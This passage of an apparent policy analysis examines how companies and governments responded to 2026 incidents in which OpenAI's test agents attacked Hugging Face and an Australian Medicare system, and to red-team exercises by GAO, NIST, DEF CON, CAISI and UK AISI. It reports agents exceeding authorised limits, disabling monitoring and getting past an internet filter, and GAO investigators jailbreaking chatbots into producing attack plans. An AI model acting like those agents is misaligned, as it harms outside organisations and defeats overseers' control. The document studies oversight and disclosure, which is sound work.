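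UK AISI's August disclosure was more useful in one respect, because it gave readers some idea of how common the problem was in its own tests. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, roughly one for every six runs, although a single run could include several.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The company acknowledged more than 80 incidents to Californian investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the state's legal complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An outsider can't tell how the other incidents compare with those 27, or how many similar test runs had no incidents.

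None of the inquiries described below names UK AISI as a target. Its openness may be one reason, but others may be that it is a government body and does not sell the models it tests.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI's behaviour before and after the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that having an outside victim affects decisions. In early July, when the damage seemed confined to its own systems, the company repaired the software and resumed testing. After the attack, it restricted access to the main model involved, moved staff to safety work and paused some of its training.

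The comparison has two weaknesses. The staff who restarted the tests did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, so better information might have stopped them even without a victim. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities, and attributes its new safeguards partly to the attack and partly to Astra.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

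In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping most work that let its most capable models use tools. News agencies disagreed about the reason. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters. The test results were enough to stop the release before the model harmed anyone outside the company, though OpenAI had already seen that summer what such results could lead to.

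These pauses delayed the companies' work, but they also have some publicity value. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies pointed to their voluntary pauses while calling for stricter rules. Outside inspectors with access to training records could confirm what stopped and for how long.

### Which official responses cite the incidents

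Several responses explicitly name an incident. Others came afterwards and may have had different causes.

| Response | Link to the incidents | Latest known position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry, 9 September | Cites the outside review of the Hugging Face attack | Answers were due on 1 October |
| Australian hearing and reviews | Address the Medicare breach directly | Government considering an AI safety law for 2027 |
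| California's lawsuit, 16 November | Cites Hugging Face and the Australian websites | No court ruling |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Asks about safety incidents, but reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure | No legal action announced by 4 November |
| White House accord, 29 September | Only follows them | Voluntary |

Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions. He relied on the review for the scale of the attack, but complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model responsible for 95% of the agents' attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). His most serious accusation, which the reviewers had not examined, was that OpenAI had known of the rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. OpenAI's admission about warning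 signs supports part of that accusation, but not the idea that the people who restarted the tests understood the danger.

Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen also cited the attack when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. The attack was not the only influence on senators. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* notes that an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety the same week.

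OpenAI's answers to Hawley do not appear to be public. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats will take control of both chambers, and their subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. The future of Hawley's inquiry will therefore depend largely on people who did not start it. Senator Hassan, who will chair the full homeland security committee, announced her planned hearing in response to the GAO's tests.

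Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, that disclosure can't have started it. Infobae attributes the investigation to the incidents involving escaped agents, which had been in the news for months when the public learned of the investigation on 30 September.

The disclosures probably influenced what the FTC asked for. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A federal group co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. That order addresses the fault the Medicare case exposed, though an Australian agency would benefit only if someone passed the report on to it.

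The FTC's investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC may only want METR's records, but a small research group may still think harder about accepting its next review if the work could bring a federal investigation.

The White House accord has the weakest connection to the incidents. Technology leaders signed it the day before the FTC investigation became public, and President Trump described it as "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Earlier that month he had called warnings about the dangers of AI a hoax. The incidents may have made companies more willing to sign, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

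### California's case against OpenAI

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation after the Hugging Face attack. In his lawsuit, he argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and so counts as a public nuisance, and that the company misled people about its safety practices. He wants court orders to change those practices, the surrender of profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. His nuisance claim would have been much weaker if there had been no outside victim, only a laboratory finding that a model could attack strangers.

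The complaint also accuses OpenAI of incomplete disclosure. It contrasts the 80 incidents with the 27 public ones and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, and nobody has shown that all of them were attacks on other organisations.

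OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring.

The gap between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public also hurt the company, though a company could conclude that publishing less is safer. A legal duty to report would reduce the disadvantage open companies face when their competitors stay quiet. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome such a duty in Australia.

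### Whether outside harm made the difference

When the tests harmed outsiders, they drew in people who could not easily have acted on a laboratory result. Hugging Face had its own evidence and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish it. Australia's parliament could demand an explanation because the breach involved an Australian public service. The problem had what Cash and colleagues call salience for both, because it had reached their own systems.

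Reaching real organisations did not make a test draw a faster or more forceful response from the US government. The June order took Anthropic's models offline one day after Amazon warned about a jailbreak. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, California was only starting to ask a court to change OpenAI's practices. A better explanation than the size of the harm is that Anthropic's Fable 5 was on general sale and officials had the power to act against it, while the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had already deactivated.

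The harm was also modest. The intruders accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face and obtained statistics in Australia. Officials may therefore have reacted mainly to the loss of control, and might have reacted in much the same way if the intruders had escaped without accessing anyone's data.

OpenAI's list of more than 80 incidents could help researchers separate these explanations. For each incident, they could record whether an outsider suffered a loss, how far the agents exceeded their limits, when OpenAI told those affected, and what officials and the company then did. They would need the unpublished incidents as well as the 27 public ones, because the public cases may be those that victims were most likely to discover.

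## Red-team exercises run or backed by governments

Hugging Face and the Australian government had to deal with OpenAI's runaway agents because the agents had entered their systems. A planned red-team exercise usually has no outside victim, so its findings lead to nothing unless someone publishes them or takes them to a person who can act. American and British officials ran or supported several such exercises between 2023 and 2026. Every exercise exposed flaws. Some were fixed within days, but one report was never published.

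### The GAO's covert tests

Senator Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy. She was then the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, according to MeriTalk. GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose the four most-used American platforms, then randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

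The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). Every platform resisted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or deleting an answer. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators used common techniques to get past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

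Some safeguards worked too late. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, IBTimes UK reports. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. A late suspension might help police find a user, but the user would still have any answers they had already copied.

GAO withheld the prompts, the technical instructions and the name of the platform behind each plan. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, told Cybernews that there was a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. He thought staying silent would mean ignoring the problem.

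Developers need some detail about the prompts to fix the flaws, even though withholding them from the public is easy to defend. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. OpenAI was able to review hundreds of the prompts.

### How GAO judged the plans

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander told investigators that the explosive device would detonate. The investigators did not test every instruction, and they changed some checks for safety.

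These checks are good evidence that important parts of the information were correct, but weaker evidence that the plans would have succeeded, because an attacker also has to obtain materials and avoid attention. GAO acknowledged that success would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms supplied. Homeland Security News Wire similarly says that how much a weak chatbot safeguard matters depends on the other defences behind it, most of which it considers unfinished.

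The plans also contained errors. One proposed date did not match a scheduled event, some maps were wrong, and some answers overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". But FedScoop reported that only two platforms gave exact dates, and Homeland Security News Wire reported that both were in the bombing scenario. The wrong date therefore seems to have come from one of them, so Walsh may have meant only that their technical instructions were accurate.

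### The companies' objections

| Objection | Who raised it | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with ordinary web searches | Anthropic | A controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring a gain in speed was outside the audit's scope |
| Too few trials, and different scenarios for different platforms | Anthropic | Agreed that the results lack statistical significance and don't support comparisons |
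| Newer models have better safeguards | All four companies | The tests captured one point in time |
| Unclear which details came from ChatGPT | OpenAI | The methodology gives more information, and ChatGPT did supply details that an attacker could use |

The lack of a web-search comparison is the most serious weakness because GAO made a claim about speed. GAO wrote that the details were "not novel" but that AI had taken hours to complete plans that "could have taken weeks or months", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO could have timed a second team working on the same scenarios with only a search engine, but it did not, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. RAND's 2023 planning exercise did include internet-only teams and found no significant difference between them and the teams with chatbots, though it tested much older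 chatbots.

The small number of trials matters less for GAO's main finding, because one success proves that a bypass is possible. It doesn't show how often a bypass would work. If an attempt is a whole project lasting up to 12 hours, not a single prompt, then one success in one attempt gives a standard 95% interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%. If all four platforms were equally easy to bypass, four successes in four attempts would narrow that to about 40% to 100%.

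OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and told GAO that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. According to FedScoop, Walsh said that one company, probably OpenAI, had divided more than 300 prompts roughly equally among harmless answers, refusals and safer alternatives. He called this "almost showing off their safeguards", but said the safeguards had not always worked and the investigators had got the information they wanted.

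If each request independently has a 1% chance of producing a prohibited answer, a user who sends 325 requests has a 96% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99³²⁵). Real requests are not independent, because users learn from refusals, and one prohibited answer may not be enough for an attack. Still, a developer can truthfully report that its model handles 99% of requests properly even though a patient user nearly always gets a prohibited answer.

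The companies were right that the models had changed by November. But when OpenAI replayed the old requests on GPT-6 Astra, it gave the new model an easier test than the investigators had given the old one, because a red-teamer who met a new refusal would have tried something else. The replay is evidence that those requests no longer work as well, but GAO would have to repeat the exercise with fresh prompts to find out whether the new model is harder to misuse.

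OpenAI's complaint about the origin of the details matters for uplift, because if the investigators supplied the hardest parts, a less experienced user would get much less from the same chatbot. GAO could address this without helping an attacker by publishing how many elements of each plan came from the chatbot, from other sources and from the investigators.

SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, objected that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. This defence is weak because an attacker in the United States can also pay for an account.

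### What GAO, the senator and the headlines claimed

GAO used stronger words in the parts of its work that most people read. In its detailed finding, it called the plans "largely viable". In its summary, it wrote that the platforms had produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". In the "Fast Facts" for general readers, it referred to "verified, feasible attacks", although nobody had carried out an attack.

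Hassan went further than GAO when she referred to a "concrete playbook", and she left out GAO's warning that the time depends on the user's experience. She also said an attack was a matter of "when — not if" unless Congress acted. GAO described a growing risk but made no such prediction.

The title of the GAO report makes it fairly clear that people used the platforms to create the plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) keeps that meaning and adds the test and the safeguards. Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) attributes the plans entirely to the platforms. The CBS News headline adds that the platforms did this "when asked to", which hides the refusals. None of the three headlines includes the fact that the information was already available.

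GAO is partly responsible for this, because it wrote in its summary that each platform had taken less than 12 hours "to generate the attack plans". Sumner and colleagues found the same pattern in health news, where most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases.

Walsh also gave journalists two different messages to choose from. According to FedScoop, he brought up the film *The Terminator* in GAO's 12-minute video about the work and called current technology "a step before that". However, he told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us" but AI making it easier for people to harm each other. The second description fits the test much better, because the intentions and the requests came from human investigators.

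### What has followed the GAO report

The main official response so far is Hassan's promised hearing, which can't take place until the new Congress begins in January 2027. She has said she will look into requiring more rigorous safety testing, which could include mandatory tests before release, according to Homeland Security News Wire. She also wants companies to report illegal activity to the police. Scripps News reports that GAO planned to send copies of the report to congressional committees.

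GAO made no recommendations. According to FedScoop, Walsh explained that GAO usually advises government agencies, but this time it had reviewed private companies' products. When GAO covertly tests an agency, its investigators end by telling officials what happened and suggesting remedies if necessary, in a "corrective action briefing", according to GAO's *Investigative Operations*. In one such test, investigators used counterfeit documents to bring radioactive material across the country's northern and southern borders. An agency that fails such a test has to answer to Congress for it. The AI companies wrote letters to GAO, but nobody could require them to fix anything.

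The timing helped Hassan. GAO dated the report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November, two weeks after the congressional elections. GAO lets a member of Congress who requested a report delay its release for up to 30 days, so the gap may have been routine. Hassan's party was in the minority when she asked for the tests, but by the time the public saw the results, she was about to lead a committee that could hold hearings on them.

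### The NIST exercise and its unpublished report

The NIST exercise of autumn 2024 had the opposite timing. Its October event, which produced the 139 findings, took place less than two weeks before Americans elected a new president. The exercise was part of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme for testing AI systems. It enrolled 457 people, and about 40 took part in the October event.

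Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report went unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment, which leaves the sources' account unconfirmed. A former NIST staffer said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of president was probably not the only reason.

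Because the report was not published, companies and outside researchers who use NIST's AI risk framework could not use its evidence about which risk categories worked in practice. Participants had used NIST's list of AI risks, which is based on that framework, and WIRED reported that some of its categories had proved too vague to be useful. In July 2025 President Trump's AI action plan called for NIST to revise the framework by removing terms such as "misinformation". The evidence could have helped the staff who had to make that revision, and they may have used it, since an unpublished report can still circulate inside an agency.

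Publishing the report could also have let other testers check the 139 findings and retest the systems after repairs. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws were serious or whether the developers fixed them.

### DEF CON 2023

The White House had supported a much larger exercise at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. More than 2,200 people attacked language models from eight companies. In one case, testers asked a model for a fictional story about President Ronald Reagan as a Soviet spy, then had it rewrite the story as news, according to Foreign Policy's *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024).

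On 29 August, the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) said that the organisers were still analysing the results and planned to give the companies the data before publishing a full report. The announcement also claimed that the event had shown how effective outside red-teaming can be. Officials could already know that volunteers had found flaws, but not how many attacks had worked or whether the companies would fix anything.

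Foreign Policy covered the findings on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI, which mentions red-teaming many times, the previous October, so the published findings can't have influenced it. The event itself might have, by showing officials that companies would let thousands of strangers attack their models. The case fits Weiss's idea of political use, because the exercise supported a policy the White House already favoured and could do so before anyone had analysed the results.

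The delay made the findings less useful for voters and election officials. Foreign Policy pointed out that more than half of the world's population lived in countries with elections in 2024. By April, companies had replaced some of the models that volunteers had attacked in August.

A smaller exercise produced results faster. In January 2024 the journalist Julia Angwin and the former White House official Alondra Nelson brought together journalists, experts and election officials from several US states to test how accurately models answered questions about the coming election. The organisers published the results the next month, but the officials had already seen the errors during the test.

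### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI chose as a baseline. This kind of comparison helps buyers choose between models, but it does not measure uplift.

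Many federal agencies had banned DeepSeek before CAISI's evaluation came out, so the evaluation can't have caused those bans. FedScoop described the bans in August 2025, and Reuters had reported in March that parts of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. The evaluation could have helped agencies defend these decisions or discouraged others from adopting DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether any agency changed its rules because of the findings.

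The Trump administration's action plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese models, so CAISI was publishing a result that its political leaders wanted. Officials already opposed the product, which makes the evaluation a poor test of whether evidence changes their minds, though this doesn't make its numbers wrong.

Red-teaming at the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, was tied more directly to a decision. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that GSA approved families of models if they passed its tests, and that a safety board would consider the results. A bad result could therefore keep a model from being approved, and no new legislation would be needed. DellaVigna and colleagues' findings about American cities suggest that a routine like this should make officials more likely to use the evidence.

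But GSA's tests did not delay every deal. In July 2025 xAI announced that it was working with GSA to offer its models to the government, before Whitman's team had finished evaluating Grok. The announcement may have concerned a separate purchasing arrangement, but it shows that a test can apply to only some of the routes into government.

### UK AISI's private reports to developers

UK AISI usually tells the developer about a flaw before it tells anyone else. The developer agrees to give the institute access to a model, often before release. The testers attack the model and privately report the weaknesses they find to the developer, who can then change the safeguards and let the testers try again.

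OpenAI wrote in 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of these reports led to engineering fixes, changes in enforcement or new training for classifiers. CAISI's reports had similar effects, and OpenAI wrote that it fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Anthropic wrote that a jailbreak found in similar government testing led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching only that technique would have left the underlying weakness in place.

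When the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

UK AISI is a research body, not a regulator, so its findings are not binding. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, delay a launch or fix a flaw. British ministers could use its findings to argue for such powers.

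Developers still have reasons to act on the reports. A private report lets them fix a specific flaw before attackers find it, and the testers may well look for that flaw again in the next model. Fixing a jailbreak is also much cheaper than cancelling a release. If UK AISI reported that a model was too dangerous to sell under any safeguards, a company might be far less cooperative, and these accounts of successful repairs would be a poor guide to its response.

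The privacy that makes developers willing to cooperate also makes the results hard to judge. UK AISI publishes some of its work, including its test of Mythos Preview and its August 2026 disclosure about its own agents. But accounts of fixes come mainly from developers, who have little reason to list the reports they ignored. UK AISI could publish how many flaws it reported to each company in a year, how many the company fixed, and how many fixes held up in a second test. Officials could learn a lot from these counts about whether voluntary testing works, and publishing them would not help attackers.

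### Comparing the exercises

| Exercise | Who asked for it | Who controlled the results | Timing | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Outside organisers, with White House support | The organisers | Findings came seven months before the 2024 election | Press coverage, and data for the companies |
| NIST's ARIA exercise, 2024 | NIST | NIST | Less than two weeks before the 2024 election | No official publication |
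| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | The Trump administration | CAISI | Eight months into a new presidency | Press coverage, but many bans came earlier |
| UK AISI's tests | UK AISI, by agreement with developers | UK AISI and the developers | Often before a model's release | Repairs, mostly reported by the developers |
| GAO's tests, 2026 | A senator | GAO | Released two weeks after the 2026 elections | Press coverage, official citation and a promised hearing |

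Nobody was legally required to fix the flaws in any of these cases, so a legal duty can't explain why the responses differed. Control over the results explains more about why publication differed. NIST and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. Publishing NIST's report apparently risked annoying an incoming administration, while CAISI's evaluation supported one already in office. GAO works for Congress, so the president's appointees could not stop it from publishing an awkward result.

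Publication did not determine whether developers made repairs. UK AISI reported its findings privately, and developers made repairs because the reports identified specific weaknesses they could fix. GAO got far more public attention, but Anthropic still had to ask for the details. Testers could combine private reporting with publication through coordinated disclosure, as in the Gender Shades audit, and publish the results of a retest.

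Who requested a test mainly affected what happened after publication. Hassan had a personal stake in using the GAO findings because she had requested them, and she would soon have the power to hold a hearing. The DEF CON and NIST exercises had institutional supporters, but no legislator had publicly tied a planned hearing to their results.

Elections help explain the contrast between GAO and NIST, but with only one case of each kind, other differences could matter just as much. GAO's finding about bombs and the power grid was easier to explain to the public than a list of 139 flaws, and GAO routinely publishes reports. NIST could have reduced the political risk by announcing a publication date before the exercise began. Officials could still have withheld the report, but only by missing a public deadline.
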